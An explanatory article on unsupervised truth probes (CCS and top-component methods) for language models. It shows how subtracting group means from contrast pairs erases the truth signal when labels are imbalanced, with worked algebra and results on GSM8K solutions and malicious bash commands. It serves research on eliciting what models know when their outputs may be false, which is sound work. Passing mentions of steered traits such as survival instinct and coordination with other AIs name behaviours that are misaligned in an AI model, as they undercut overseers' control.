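# When removing nuisance directions from contrast pairs also removes the truth signal

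## What is a contrast pair, and what is removed from it before probing?

Researchers use probing techniques to find out what information a language model holds internally. They read the numbers that the model computes on the way to its output. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a vector for each token, called an activation, which is often several thousand numbers long. One can picture an activation as a point in a space with one dimension for each number.

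Features of a text often correspond to directions in activation space. For example, if many pairs of sentences differ only in tense, the activations of the past-tense versions may all be shifted in the same direction from those of the present-tense versions. A linear probe is a simple classifier that relies on this by scoring an activation according to its position along one direction. With enough statements already labeled true or false, finding a direction that separates the two is routine supervised learning.

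In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) introduced Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), which trains a linear probe for truth without labels, for cases where no trustworthy labels exist. They were worried about models that learn to imitate human mistakes or to produce text that human raters merely like. Such a model may output falsehoods while its activations still carry information about what is true.

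### One question, two statements

A contrast pair is the same question written out twice, each time with a different answer at the end. For example, the question might be whether the sentiment of the film review "I loved this movie." is positive. One text ends with "Yes" and the other with "No", and the appended word is called the answer token. Burns and colleagues use the same review as an example, but with "positive" and "negative" as the answers, and any two mutually exclusive answers will do.

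The label of a question is its correct answer, which is "Yes" for this review and "No" for a review that reads "I hated this movie." Truth is a property of the completed text, question and answer together. Every pair holds one true statement and one false one, whatever the label. The "Yes" texts are true for favourable reviews and false for hostile ones, so a probe for truth has to score the "Yes" text high for the first review and low for the second. A probe that detects only the answer word scores every "Yes" text high.

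To get the activations, researchers run the model on each text and keep the vector at the last token, where the model has processed both the question and the answer. Burns and colleagues used the last layer in their main experiments, though they found that middle layers worked better for some models.

### Subtracting the group means

Two things distinguish the activations in a pair. One text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", and one is true and the other false. Burns and colleagues want the second difference and regard the first as a nuisance, so they try to remove it before any training. They average all the "Yes" activations, subtract that average from each of them, and do the same for "No":

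c⁺ = a⁺ − μ⁺  and  c⁻ = a⁻ − μ⁻

Here a⁺ and a⁻ are the activations of the two texts, μ⁺ and μ⁻ are the group averages, and c⁺ and c⁻ are the probe's inputs. After the subtraction, the "Yes" and "No" activations no longer form two separate clusters. The nuisance is probably large. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), who still use the same subtraction in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, expect most of the raw difference within a pair to come from the appended token.

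For example, suppose each activation is a single number, the word "Yes" adds 10 to it, and the statement being true adds 2.

| Review | Answer token | Completed statement | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I loved this movie." | Yes | true | 12 | +1 |
| "I loved this movie." | No | false | 0 | −1 |
| "I hated this movie." | Yes | false | 10 | −1 |
| "I hated this movie." | No | true | 2 | +1 |

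The "Yes" average is 11 and the "No" average is 1. Before the subtraction, the values in the column mostly depend on which word came last. Subtracting each group's average leaves the true statements at +1 and the false ones at −1.

Suppose the answer-token offset s (10 in the example) and the truth gap t (2) are the same for every question. The difference a⁺ − a⁻ is s + t when the label is "Yes" and s − t when it is "No". If half the labels are "Yes", these differences average to s, so subtracting the group means leaves a difference of +t or −t. If the labels are unbalanced, the difference between the two means also contains part of the truth gap.

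Burns and colleagues balanced the labels in all their datasets, so their experiments are in the favourable case. They normalized separately for each prompt, or wording of the question, and used about nine prompts per dataset. They also rescaled the activations, but describe this step as less essential than the subtraction. *Bugs of the Initial Release of CCS*, an unsigned and undated list, notes that scaling matters a lot once training includes even slight regularization, a penalty on large probe weights. According to the same list, the released code computed the averages before splitting the data into training and test questions, which is bad practice but probably minor compared with the other bugs.

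Biologists do the same arithmetic to correct for batch effects, which Laiho, Laitinen and colleagues (2026), in *Development and comparison of evaluation metrics for batch correction reveals performance differences*, define as systematic differences between samples from different processing batches that are unrelated to biology. In a set of contrast pairs, the "Yes" texts and the "No" texts are the two batches. Biologists consistently worry about confounding, where the batch and the biological variable vary together. Bridgeford, Powell and colleagues (2025), in *When no answer is better than a wrong answer*, explain that confounding limits how well anyone can tell a real signal from a spurious one.

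### Training a probe without labels

The CCS probe turns a centred activation c into a number between 0 and 1, the probability that the statement is true:

p = σ(w · c + b)

The vector w is the probe's direction, b is a constant, and σ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Write p⁺ for the probability of the "Yes" text and p⁻ for that of the "No" text. Training adjusts w and b to minimize the sum of two losses, averaged over all pairs:

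Consistency loss = (p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))²

Confidence loss = (the smaller of p⁺ and p⁻)²

The consistency loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. A useless probe that outputs 0.5 for every text would also meet this condition, so the confidence loss adds a penalty of 0.25 for each such pair. The confidence loss would not work alone either, because a probe could make it zero by outputting 0 for both texts. Both losses are zero only when the probe gives one text in each pair a 1 and the other a 0.

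A probe can also reach zero loss without tracking truth, by outputting 1 for every text ending in "Yes" and 0 for every text ending in "No". Such a probe is very easy to find on raw activations, so the subtraction has to come first. *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya et al., 2024) states the assumption behind this step, which is that truth should be the most prominent remaining contrast once the answer-word direction is removed. This may not hold when the data contain a distractor.

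Burns and colleagues train the probe ten times from random starting points and keep the run with the lowest loss. To answer a new question they average the two available estimates of "the answer is Yes":

score = ½ (p⁺ + (1 − p⁻))

Training does not determine whether a probe score above 0.5 means "Yes" or "No", though the meaning is the same for every question. A probe that gives true statements 1 and false ones 0 has the same loss as a probe that does the reverse. Burns and colleagues evaluate both readings on the test set and report the better accuracy, so they use test labels to settle the sign, and the reported accuracy cannot fall below 50%. They also describe a way to settle it without labels, in principle. If two statements land on opposite sides, the claim that both are true must be false and the claim that at least one is true must be true, so the positions of these compound statements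 show which side is which. Laurito, Belrose and colleagues (2025) handle the ambiguity in *CCS-Lib*, a software package for such probes, by adding a learnable rescaling of the scores.

### The top-component method

Burns and colleagues also tried a simpler method, which computes the difference c⁺ − c⁻ for every pair and uses the direction along which these differences vary most as the probe. This direction is the top principal component from principal component analysis (PCA). The method labels pairs on one side of zero "Yes" and pairs on the other side "No", though the choice of which side is "Yes" is again arbitrary. It has no loss function to tune and no random starting point. Standard PCA centres its input, so it removes the difference between the group means even if nobody has subtracted them beforehand.

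They tested the methods on six models and ten datasets, including film reviews, news topics and common-sense reasoning. One model, T0, had been trained on nine of the datasets, so they left it out of the averages below.

| Method | Mean accuracy | Spread across prompts (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised probe (ceiling) | 83.7% | 2.4 |
| CCS | 71.2% | 3.2 |
| Top component | 70.1% | 4.1 |
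| Calibrated zero-shot | 67.2% | 6.1 |
| Zero-shot | 62.8% | 6.9 |

Zero-shot means prompting the model with the question and taking the answer it assigns the higher probability. The calibrated version shifts the cut-off so that half the predictions are "Yes", which is sensible when half the labels are "Yes". The supervised probe, a logistic regression trained on the correct answers, indicates how much a linear probe could extract from the same activations.

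Burns and colleagues checked whether CCS had merely learned which answer word tends to be right in a given dataset. They trained it on one dataset and tested it on the others, some with entirely different answer words. A probe trained on Amazon product reviews averaged 71.8%, slightly better than probes trained and tested on the same dataset. This is decent evidence against the answer-word explanation, although they recomputed the group means for each dataset, so they carried over only the probe's direction.

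These results date from 2022 and come from six models that are now old, including GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters. Canavan and colleagues apply the same recipe to the newer Llama 3.1, with contrast pairs, last-token activations and group mean subtraction unchanged. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) introduced a more accurate way than CCS to get answers without being given labels. It searches for a set of true/false labels that the model can predict from one another and that do not contradict each other. It scored 77% against 67% for CCS on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 90.9% against 63% on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. This method works from the model's output probabilities, so it has no group means to subtract.

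### Why both methods favour high-variance directions

CCS comes from logic and the top-component method from statistics, yet on average they end up about one percentage point apart. A textbook identity accounts for much of this. Pick any direction, and let A be the position of the centred "Yes" activation along it and B the position of the centred "No" activation. Then

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

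The top-component method picks the direction that makes the left side as large as possible. A team at EleutherAI, an AI research group, used the identity to analyse this method, and Laurito and colleagues give the same expansion. Since A and B average zero after the subtraction, the first two terms on the right are the mean squares of A and B. They are large when activations lie far from the centre, which is a form of confidence. The last term adds to the total when A and B have opposite signs, which is a form of consistency. So PCA on the differences optimizes for roughly the same two properties as the CCS loss.

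In the toy example, A is +1 and −1 for the two reviews and B is −1 and +1. Each has variance 1 and their covariance is −1, so the variance of A − B is 1 + 1 + 2 = 4. A feature that both texts in a pair share, such as the length of the review, cancels out however prominent it is in the activations. If it puts both texts of one pair at +5 and both texts of the other at −5, the variance of the difference is 25 + 25 − 50 = 0.

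The pull towards high variance is less obvious for CCS. Along a direction where activations hardly vary, every probability stays near 0.5 unless the probe's weights are enormous, so the consistency loss is trivially low but the confidence loss stays high. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, tested this on Llama-2-7b by retraining the probe with one loss at a time, on five datasets where the full method works well. With only the consistency loss, accuracy fell to between 60% and 70%. With only the confidence loss, it stayed between 81% and 100%, and on film reviews the resulting directions lay close to the direction of greatest variance (an average cosine similarity above 0.5, where 1 means identical). The confidence term, which Burns and colleagues had added to block a degenerate solution, therefore also strongly influences which direction the probe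 finds.

These results suggest that the contrast pairs account for most of the accuracy and the choice of loss for rather little. The top component achieves about 95% of CCS's gain over the 50% expected from guessing. The EleutherAI team's experiments also support this. They mixed the terms of the identity in different proportions and found that variance helped, while the consistency term did harm when they averaged over all layers, though every effect was small.

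The near-tie between CCS and the top component does not hold everywhere. On T0, the model missing from the averages, CCS reached 77.6% accuracy and the top component only 65.3%. Schouten and Bloem found a larger gap when they probed one token later. On three of their nine datasets, the top component was 94% to 100% accurate at the answer token but only 51% to 56% accurate at the full stop after it. At the full stop, truth was instead captured by the second or fourth component, which scored between 92% and 97%, and CCS still found it, with median accuracies of 92% to 98%. The CCS loss can therefore matter a good deal when some other contrast varies more than truth does.

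## What does subtracting the group means do to the truth signal?

Burns and colleagues could balance their datasets because they had the labels. Someone who trains a probe because the answers are unknown can't do this, and may have good reason to expect imbalanced data. For example, Canavan and colleagues note that in a search for malicious code, most of the available samples will probably be harmless. Angsten and Hays (2023) argued in *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* that on such data, the subtraction removes part of the truth signal along with the answer word. We can calculate how much it removes with a few lines of algebra.

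### How much of the truth gap is left

For each question, take the difference d = a⁺ − a⁻ between the activation of the "Yes" text and that of the "No" text, and suppose it has this form:

d = s + y t + noise

y is +1 if "Yes" is the correct answer and −1 if "No" is. The answer-token offset s and the truth gap t, which were single numbers in the film-review example, are now vectors, with a direction in activation space as well as a length. The noise covers everything else that differs within a pair. It averages zero and is unrelated to the label.

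Let p be the label share, the fraction of questions whose correct answer is "Yes" (not to be confused with the probe's outputs p⁺ and p⁻). Then y averages p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, and the average difference is

μ⁺ − μ⁻ = s + (2p − 1) t

Subtracting the group means from the activations takes exactly this amount off every difference. Apart from the noise, what remains is:

"Yes" questions: (s + t) − (s + (2p − 1) t) = 2(1 − p) t

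"No" questions: (s − t) − (s + (2p − 1) t) = −2p t

The subtraction removes the offset s from both lines, as intended. The distance between the two kinds of question is still 2t, whatever p is. But zero is now closer to whichever answer is more common, instead of halfway between the two.

In the film-review example, "Yes" added 10 and truth added 2. With three favourable reviews and one hostile one, the "Yes" texts have the values 12, 12, 12 and 10, which average 11.5, and the "No" texts have 0, 0, 0 and 2, which average 0.5. After each group's average is subtracted, the "Yes"-minus-"No" difference is +1 for each favourable review and −3 for the hostile one. With balanced labels, the differences would be +2 and −2. If all four reviews are favourable, every activation equals its group average, so the subtraction leaves only zeros.

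Both CCS and the top-component method favour directions with high variance, so the variance along t matters too. It is the average of the squared remainders:

p × [2(1 − p)]² + (1 − p) × [2p]² = 4p(1 − p), multiplied by |t|²

| Label share p | Left of t for "Yes" questions | Left of t for "No" questions | Variance factor 4p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +1.0 | −1.0 | 1 |
| 0.8 | +0.4 | −1.6 | 0.64 |
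| 0.95 | +0.1 | −1.9 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 0 | (no such questions) | 0 |

Mild imbalance has little effect. The factor is still 0.96 at p = 0.6 and 0.84 at p = 0.7, but it falls quickly after that. Swapping "Yes" and "No" gives the same figures, so a share of 0.2 is as harmful as 0.8.

Subtracting the group means can harm a probe in three ways, which call for different remedies. The probe may have the right direction but the wrong cut-off, it may track some other feature, or there may be no truth signal left to detect.

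### Losing the threshold

Suppose a probe has found the exact direction of t, |t| is 2, the noise has a standard deviation of 1, and 90% of the answers are "Yes" (p = 0.9). If the researcher knew s and put the cut-off there, the "Yes" and "No" questions would centre two standard deviations on either side of it, and the probe would get about 98% of them right. After the subtraction, the "Yes" questions centre on +0.4 and the "No" questions on −3.6, with the cut-off at zero. Nearly all the "No" questions fall on the correct side, but only 66% of the "Yes" questions do. Overall accuracy is about 69%, which is worse than answering "Yes" every time, which would get 90%. Accuracy is 83% at p = 0.8 and 60% at p = 0.95.

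One might expect the constant b in the CCS probe to correct for this, since its job is to shift the cut-off. It cannot. The probe answers "Yes" when ½(p⁺ + 1 − p⁻) is above 0.5, which is the same as p⁺ > p⁻. The sigmoid preserves order, so this amounts to

w · c⁺ + b > w · c⁻ + b

and b drops out. The cut-off stays at a difference of zero however training sets b. The top-component method has the same fixed cut-off.

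The ranking of the questions, however, is unaffected. AUROC measures this ranking as the chance that a randomly chosen "Yes" question scores above a randomly chosen "No" question, with 0.5 for guessing. The two groups still lie 4 apart, so AUROC in the example is about 0.998, the same as with balanced labels. Reporting only accuracy can therefore make a good direction look poor, and reporting only AUROC hides the moved threshold. Canavan and colleagues use AUROC for their test on malicious commands, so a moved threshold cannot explain any loss in their probes' performance there.

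A researcher who knew p could recover most of the lost accuracy without labels for individual questions. In the example, labeling the top 90% of scores "Yes" would bring accuracy to about 99%, if the researcher also knew which end of the scale meant "Yes".

The threshold also depends on which questions are used to compute the group means. If the means are computed from the test set, as in the transfer tests by Burns and colleagues, a probe trained at p = 0.9 and tested on balanced questions has the correct threshold again, and its accuracy returns to 98% if its direction is right. With the training means, it would score about 83% on the same questions. But a probe with a perfect direction learned from balanced data would still score 69% on a test set with p = 0.9 if the means were computed from that test set.

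### Losing the direction

So far, the probe has been given the direction of t. An unsupervised method has to find that direction, and it may instead find a distractor, a feature other than truth that a probe can detect. We assume a distractor at right angles to t that is unrelated to the correct answers and has a variance of 1.5 among the pair differences. We also assume the noise is equally strong in every direction.

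With balanced labels, the truth signal has a variance of 4, and the top-component method finds it easily. At a label share of p, the signal's variance is 16p(1 − p), which falls to the distractor's variance of 1.5 at p ≈ 0.895. In the example with p = 0.9, it is 1.44, so the top-component method would pick the distractor, and AUROC for truth would fall from 0.998 to 0.5.

For a distractor of variance v, smaller than |t|², the crossing point is

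p = ½ (1 + √(1 − v / |t|²))

A distractor with a tenth of truth's balanced variance becomes the top component only at about p = 0.97. One with half of truth's balanced variance does so at 0.85, and one with nine tenths at 0.66. Whether a given imbalance matters therefore depends heavily on what else varies in the data, so it is hard to name a label share that is safe in general. In this idealized setting, the top component switches abruptly from t to the distractor direction at the crossing. In a finite sample, or with a distractor partly related to the correct answer, it would point somewhere in between.

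CCS has no equally clear crossing point. If the truth gap divides evenly between the two texts of a pair, their centred positions are +(1 − p)t and −(1 − p)t for a "Yes" question. These are exact opposites, so the consistency loss doesn't penalise them. But the confidence loss penalises outputs near 0.5. At p = 0.9, nine pairs in ten lie only 0.2 from the centre on each side, where the probe outputs a value near 0.5 unless its weights are large, and large weights also amplify the noise. Schouten and Bloem's experiments, which removed one loss at a time, suggest that the confidence loss will then pull the probe towards a direction with more spread.

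Distractors of this kind also occur naturally. In COPA, one of the datasets Schouten and Bloem examined, the task is to choose which of two events is the more likely cause or effect of a third. The direction with the strongest contrast in each pair followed sentiment, because one option was often more pleasant than the other. The second-strongest direction carried the truth signal, predicting the correct answer with 70% accuracy, slightly above the 68% of the best CCS run.

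The truth signal can remain in the activations even when the direction is lost. At p = 0.9, a supervised probe trained on the same centred activations could still recover t, given enough labeled examples of both answers. In COPA, a few labels would be enough to show that the second direction is the one to use.

### Losing the signal

At p = 1, every difference is s + t plus noise. The average is s + t, so subtracting it leaves only noise. No method can find truth in these centred differences, because nothing in them depends on t. Laurito and colleagues also divide by the standard deviation, but this only rescales the noise.

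The subtraction leaves the language model unchanged, so the truth gap would appear again if the same model were run on a mixed set of questions. Even in the one-sided set, all of t is still in the mean that the researcher subtracted.

Steering research uses this. Steering means adding a fixed vector to a model's activations to change its behaviour, and several methods derive that vector from contrast pairs. In *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (Im and Li, 2025), one text of each pair shows the wanted behaviour and the other does not. The researchers know which is which and always subtract in the same order, so p is 1 by construction. In the ideal case, every difference is then the same vector. The mean of the differences equals that vector, while the top principal component is undefined because identical differences have no variance. Im and Li also prove that the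 mean difference is the best single vector to add to unwanted activations to turn them into wanted ones, as measured by average squared error.

Their experiments on a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model are consistent with this. They steered the model on multiple-choice questions about seven behaviours, including refusal and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction).

| Behaviour | Accuracy with the mean of differences | Accuracy with the top component |
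|---|---|---|
| Coordination with other AIs | 74% | 48% |
| Corrigibility | 90% | 68% |
| One-box tendency | 64% | 48% |
| Refusal | 90% | 64% |
| Self-awareness | 80% | 32% |
| Survival instinct | 64% | 58% |
| Wealth seeking | 62% | 56% |

The mean does better on all seven, though by only six points on the last two. For corrigibility, the activations varied most in a direction nearly perpendicular to the shift between wanted and unwanted texts. This experiment tested steering rather than truth detection, and the mean was safe to use because labels were available to orient the pairs. An unsupervised truth probe can't use the mean this way, because its mean also contains s.

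### When the model is surer of some answers than of others

The calculation at p = 1 depends on y taking only two values, as if a model represented every true statement equally strongly. A result from Canavan and colleagues gives some reason to doubt this. They point out that the subtraction should remove the truth signal when every training example is an incorrect mathematical solution, yet their probes trained on such examples did about as well as those trained on balanced data, or better.

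A more realistic y would be graded. Let it run from −1, when the model is certain that the answer is "No", through 0, when it is undecided, to +1, when it is certain of "Yes". Philosophers call such a degree of belief a credence, and EleutherAI's analysis of the top-component method uses the same word for a probe's score. After the subtraction, the remainder for each question is y minus the average y, times t. The variance along t is therefore

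Var(y) |t|²

One can split Var(y) by the correct answer. Let m₁ and v₁ be the mean and variance of y among questions whose answer is "Yes", and m₀ and v₀ the same for "No". Then

Var(y) = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀)² + p v₁ + (1 − p) v₀

If y takes only two values, the means are +1 and −1 and the other two variances are zero, so the result is again 4p(1 − p). If y is graded, the first term still disappears at p = 1, but v₁ remains.

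For example, suppose every correct answer is "Yes" and the model's y is 0.98 for the easy half of the questions and 0.2 for the hard half. The average is 0.59, so the subtraction leaves +0.39 for the easy questions and −0.39 for the hard ones. The variance factor is 0.15, compared with 0.50 if half the answers were "Yes" and the "Yes" and "No" questions had the same mix of easy and hard. About 30% of the variance along t therefore remains, even though the correct answer never varies.

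On its training set, such a probe separates the answers the model is sure of from those it doubts, and with a cut-off at zero it would call every hard question "No". But it points in the same direction as t, so it could tell true from false quite well on a mixed set with newly computed group means. This may be what happened with the incorrect mathematical solutions, since a wrong solution can be blatantly wrong or nearly right, and the model's credences could spread accordingly. Measuring that spread would test this conjecture.

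Graded credences also have drawbacks. A model that is often unsure produces less variance along t to begin with, so a distractor can take over at a lower p. In the earlier example with |t| = 2, the distractor of variance 1.5 would now take over at p ≈ 0.80 instead of 0.895. The surviving variation also follows difficulty, and harder questions may differ from easy ones in length or subject, so the probe could pick up those differences instead.

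### Why one unlabelled set cannot show what was removed

We cannot tell from the discarded mean how much of it was truth, because it is a single vector, s + (2p − 1)t, and s, t and p are all unknown. Suppose every difference in the film-review example is 12. The offset could be 10 with a truth gap of 2 and all the answers "Yes", 12 with no truth gap, or 14 with a truth gap of 2 and all the answers "No". The data are identical in each case. Knowing p would not be enough either. At p = 0.9 the mean is s + 0.8t, which could still divide between the two vectors in any proportion.

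Work on learning from unlabelled data has reached the same limit. *Binary Classification from Multiple Unlabeled Datasets via Surrogate Set Classification* (2021) notes that nobody can learn label shares from such data "without any assumptions". In a related result, Lu, Niu and colleagues prove in *On the Minimal Supervision for Training Any Binary Classifier* (2018) that an arbitrary classifier's error can be estimated without bias from two unlabelled sets with different, known label shares, but not from a single set, even when its label share is known.

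With some assumptions, one set can be enough to recover s. In the film-review example with three favourable reviews and one hostile one, the raw differences are 12, 12, 12 and 8. If these are two clusters separated by truth, the point halfway between them is 10, which is s. *Inference for Mixtures of Symmetric Distributions* (Hunter, Wang and Hettmansperger, 2007) gives conditions for this kind of recovery when the clusters overlap. If the clusters have the same symmetric shape and differ only in position, a single sample determines both centres and both shares, except when a share is 0, ½ or 1.

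The exceptions are unfortunate for contrast pairs because they include both the case where the subtraction does no harm (p = ½) and the case where it removes a two-valued truth signal completely (p = 1). In both cases, the differences as a whole are symmetric. Hunter and colleagues give an example with equal numbers of observations at 0, 2, 4 and 6, which could be two clusters centred on 1 and 5, two clusters centred on 2 and 4, or one symmetric cluster centred on 3. If these were pair differences, s would be 3 under either two-cluster reading. Under the single-cluster reading, 3 would be s + t or s − t, and the data would not determine the size of t.

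Assuming the wrong shape can also cause large errors. Hunter and colleagues simulated two clusters centred on −1 and +1, holding 30% and 70% of the data. Both had sharper peaks and heavier tails than a bell curve. Their method estimated the centres at −1.04 and 0.97 and the smaller share at 33%. The usual method, which assumes bell curves, put the centres at −5.48 and 0.33 and the smaller share at 0.6%. Using the halfway point between the usual method's centres to estimate s would give about −2.6 instead of 0.

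Even two obvious clusters may not correspond to the true and false answers. Lu and colleagues object to using clusters in place of labels because a cluster rarely matches exactly one class in practice. A strong distractor also produces clusters. Graded credences add another difficulty because a model's uncertainty may not be spread symmetrically.

### Where the additive model breaks down

The form s + y t assumes very little about the averages of a single set of questions, because any two averages can be written as their midpoint plus or minus half the difference between them. The assumptions start to matter when s or t changes between kinds of question, or when the effects of the answer word and of truth depend on a third feature of the text, since the effects then no longer simply add up.

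Suppose the offset is s₁ for half the prompts and s₂ for the other half, perhaps because they end in different words. The group means contain only the average offset, so subtracting them leaves +½(s₁ − s₂) in the first half and −½(s₁ − s₂) in the second. Laurito and colleagues derive a remainder of this form for models that represent combinations of features along directions of their own. This remainder is a new distractor, created by the answer word, with variance ¼|s₁ − s₂|². Since s is large, a small relative change in it is enough to create a sizable distractor. With an offset of around 10, a difference of about 2.4 between the two kinds of prompt would produce the distractor of variance 1.5. Their derivation also assumes that p = ½, so the truth terms have evenly split signs and cancel out of the mean. At any other label share, the mean would contain part of those terms, and the subtraction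 would remove that part too.

The problem is worse if the offset changes with the correct answer. If questions whose answer is "Yes" have offset s₁ and those whose answer is "No" have s₂, the differences behave as if the truth gap were t + ½(s₁ − s₂). A probe would find this combined direction and score well on the same kind of data, but you could not tell from the centred activations which part was truth. The probe's score could fall sharply on questions where the offset does not change with the answer in the same way.

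The truth gap may also vary. If only its length changes, the graded-credence formulas apply, but if its direction changes between topics, balancing the labels overall is no longer enough to preserve the truth signal. Suppose two topics of equal size have truth gaps t₁ and t₂, and every answer is "Yes" in the first topic and "No" in the second. The label share is exactly ½, yet the subtraction leaves ½(t₁ + t₂) for the first topic and −½(t₁ + t₂) for the second. If t₁ and t₂ are equal, nothing is lost. If they have the same length, the subtraction removes half the variance when they are at right angles and all of it when they are opposite.

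Some directions do partly reverse. Schouten and Bloem probed Llama-2 with statements about which country a city is in, some of them negated. One direction separated true statements from false ones. Another separated them by whether the claim would be true without its "not", so true plain statements and true negated statements fell on opposite sides. If all the plain statements in a dataset were true and all the negated ones false, subtracting the group means would keep the first direction and delete the second. If both kinds were half true and half false, it would keep both. True and false statements therefore have to be balanced within each kind, and checking this takes more labels than checking the overall share of true statements.

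## Do probes fail in practice when most answers are the same?

Angsten and Hays noticed the problem of unbalanced labels while trying to replicate the CCS experiments. Since balancing a dataset takes labels, they argued that the method, as tested, was not purely unsupervised. The problem is easy to miss because half the texts in any set of contrast pairs are true, even when most answers are the same.

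Their schematic example has a label share of one third. After the subtraction, one pair in three has swapped sides, so its false text lies further along the truth direction than its true text. A probe with exactly the right direction then gets 66.7% of the questions right. The example depends on unequal truth gaps, because no pair would swap if every question had the same gap. Suppose that, leaving aside the answer-token offset, the differences along t are +2 for one "Yes" question and −3 and −0.4 for two "No" questions. Their average is about −0.47, and subtracting it gives +2.47, −2.53 and +0.07, so the last question changes sides. Pairs can swap in this way when their questions have the more common answer and a weak truth signal.

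Angsten and Hays tested the effect of imbalance on real data, using some of the models and datasets that Burns and colleagues had used. They discarded questions with one of the two labels until they reached the imbalance they wanted. On IMDb, which contains film reviews, the accuracy and AUROC of CCS both fell considerably once the split reached 20/80. On RTE, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, the decline was milder and became considerable only at 10/90. They found CCS surprisingly robust on some datasets, but judged the losses large enough to be a serious obstacle to using it.

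The fall in AUROC is more informative than the fall in accuracy because a moved threshold cannot cause it. The IMDb probes must also have ended up with a worse direction. In the idealized calculation, a distractor replaces truth as the top component at a 20/80 split if it has 64% of the variance truth has when answers are balanced, and at 10/90 if it has 36%. That calculation does not strictly apply to CCS, and Angsten and Hays did not measure the competing directions, so these figures are only a rough guide to how strong those directions were.

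Accuracy may decline less on RTE because the probes start near guessing and have little accuracy to lose, not because they are robust. When Schouten and Bloem ran CCS on Llama-2-7b without any deliberate imbalance, it averaged 87% accuracy on IMDb and 54% on RTE at the answer token. On RTE, the top component scored 49% and the second 68%, so a contrast other than truth already ranked first. This explanation is a conjecture, because Angsten and Hays used different models. One could test it by comparing what fraction of its original gain over guessing each probe keeps.

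### Training on only right or only wrong solutions

Canavan and colleagues increased the imbalance until every solution in the training set had the same label. They used solutions that language models had written for GSM8K problems, keeping one correct and one incorrect solution per problem. Each prompt contains the problem, a solution and the words "I think this claim is", followed by a positive or negative answer token. The positive answer is right when the solution is correct, so the label share p is the share of correct solutions.

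The researchers varied this share between 0% and 100% in the training set and trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B. The model had to judge each solution without writing out any reasoning. The group means came from the training set. The researchers scored each solution by the difference between its two centred activations along the probe's direction, then measured how well these scores ranked correct solutions above incorrect ones in a test set. They used the layer where CCS worked best on the unmodified GSM8K data.

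CCS and the top-component method did much worse when all the training solutions were correct than when the data was balanced. When all the solutions were incorrect, both did at least as well as with balanced data.

The variance factor 4p(1 − p) is zero at both p = 0 and p = 1, so with a two-valued truth signal the two kinds of training set should have been equally harmful. Canavan and colleagues call the result surprising and did not test an explanation. The explanations below are inferences from their design and the algebra.

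### What could explain the asymmetry?

Normalizing the test data cannot be the cause. When all training solutions are wrong, the difference between the group means is s − t. Subtracting this from the test pairs leaves 2t for correct solutions and zero for incorrect ones, apart from noise. Subtracting different means would shift every score by the same amount, which does not affect AUROC.

A probe that points along t will therefore rank the test solutions well regardless of its training set, but this does not explain how training led the probe to t.

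Canavan and colleagues chose the sign of each unsupervised probe to maximize AUROC, so no probe can score below 0.5. This choice raises scores too little to explain the result. On a test set with 500 correct and 500 incorrect solutions, a probe whose output is unrelated to correctness would average only about 0.515 after the sign is chosen. The same choice was available at both ends, so it cannot by itself create a difference between them. Bad luck in training is also an unlikely cause, since the top-component method has no random starting point and shows the same pattern as CCS.

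Graded credence seems the best candidate explanation for the asymmetry, which would follow if the model's credence varied a lot among wrong solutions and very little among correct ones. Suppose the credence y is 0.9 for every correct solution, −0.9 for the half of wrong solutions that are blatantly wrong, and 0.7 for the other half, which look convincing.

| Training set | Variance factor if truth has two values | Variance factor with these credences |
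|---|---|---|
| All correct | 0 | 0 |
| Half correct | 1 | 0.57 |
| All incorrect | 0 | 0.64 |

With these numbers, the wrong solutions alone have slightly more variance along t than the balanced set, which could explain why some probes do better without any correct examples. We chose the numbers to fit the result, but the pattern is plausible for a model that evaluates solutions without checking them closely, since it may classify nearly any competent-looking solution as correct.

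In a forum post on the experiments, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues give a reason to expect probes to fail. The subtraction gives the "Yes" and "No" texts the same mean. When the means are equal, a convex (bowl-shaped) loss, like that of logistic regression, is lowest when a linear probe's weights are all zero, so training cannot produce a probe that tells the two groups apart better than chance. If every solution is wrong, all the "No" texts are true and all the "Yes" texts are false, so even a probe trained with the labels could not learn to tell true from false.

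This argument does not apply to CCS, whose loss is not convex, or to the top-component method, which depends on the spread of the data, not its mean. If graded credence is the explanation, both methods could succeed on one-sided data where a supervised probe trained on the same centred activations fails.

The probes may instead have learned how polished a solution looks. If wrong solutions range from polished to garbled while correct ones are nearly all polished, a probe trained on wrong solutions could pick up polish and still rank most correct solutions above most wrong ones. Since shared features cancel within a pair, polish would have to change how the model represents the answer token, for example by making "True" seem a more natural continuation. A probe could similarly learn to detect hard problems, but if the test set keeps both solutions to each problem, a probe that detects only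 difficulty will score about 0.5.

Grading errors could also contribute. If 5% of the solutions marked wrong were right, the variance factor would be 0.19 instead of zero. Such errors would explain the asymmetry only if they were rarer among the solutions marked correct.

The most useful measurement would start with a direction learned from labels on balanced data. Researchers could project correct and incorrect solutions onto this direction and compare the spread of each group. They could also measure the angle between this direction and the probe trained only on wrong solutions. A much wider spread among wrong solutions, together with a small angle, would support graded credence. Equal spreads would count strongly against it. If the angle were large and the AUROC still high, the probe would probably be using another feature. A test set of polished but wrong solutions could show whether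 that feature was polish.

Reversing the question to ask whether each solution is wrong would also help, because it swaps the correct answers without changing the solutions. If the advantage stayed with the set of wrong solutions, something in the solutions would be causing it. The answer word would be the more likely cause if the advantage moved to the set of correct solutions.

### Safe and malicious commands

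The second dataset is closer to a real search for rare failures. Each example describes a system administrator's task and lists ten commands in bash, a language for operating a computer. The prompt asks whether the commands are suspicious. Canavan and colleagues had 3,438 sequences from 157 tasks, with about two safe sequences for every malicious one. They trained on 80% and tested on the rest, with no task in both parts, and set the share of safe sequences in the training data to 50%, 99% or 100%.

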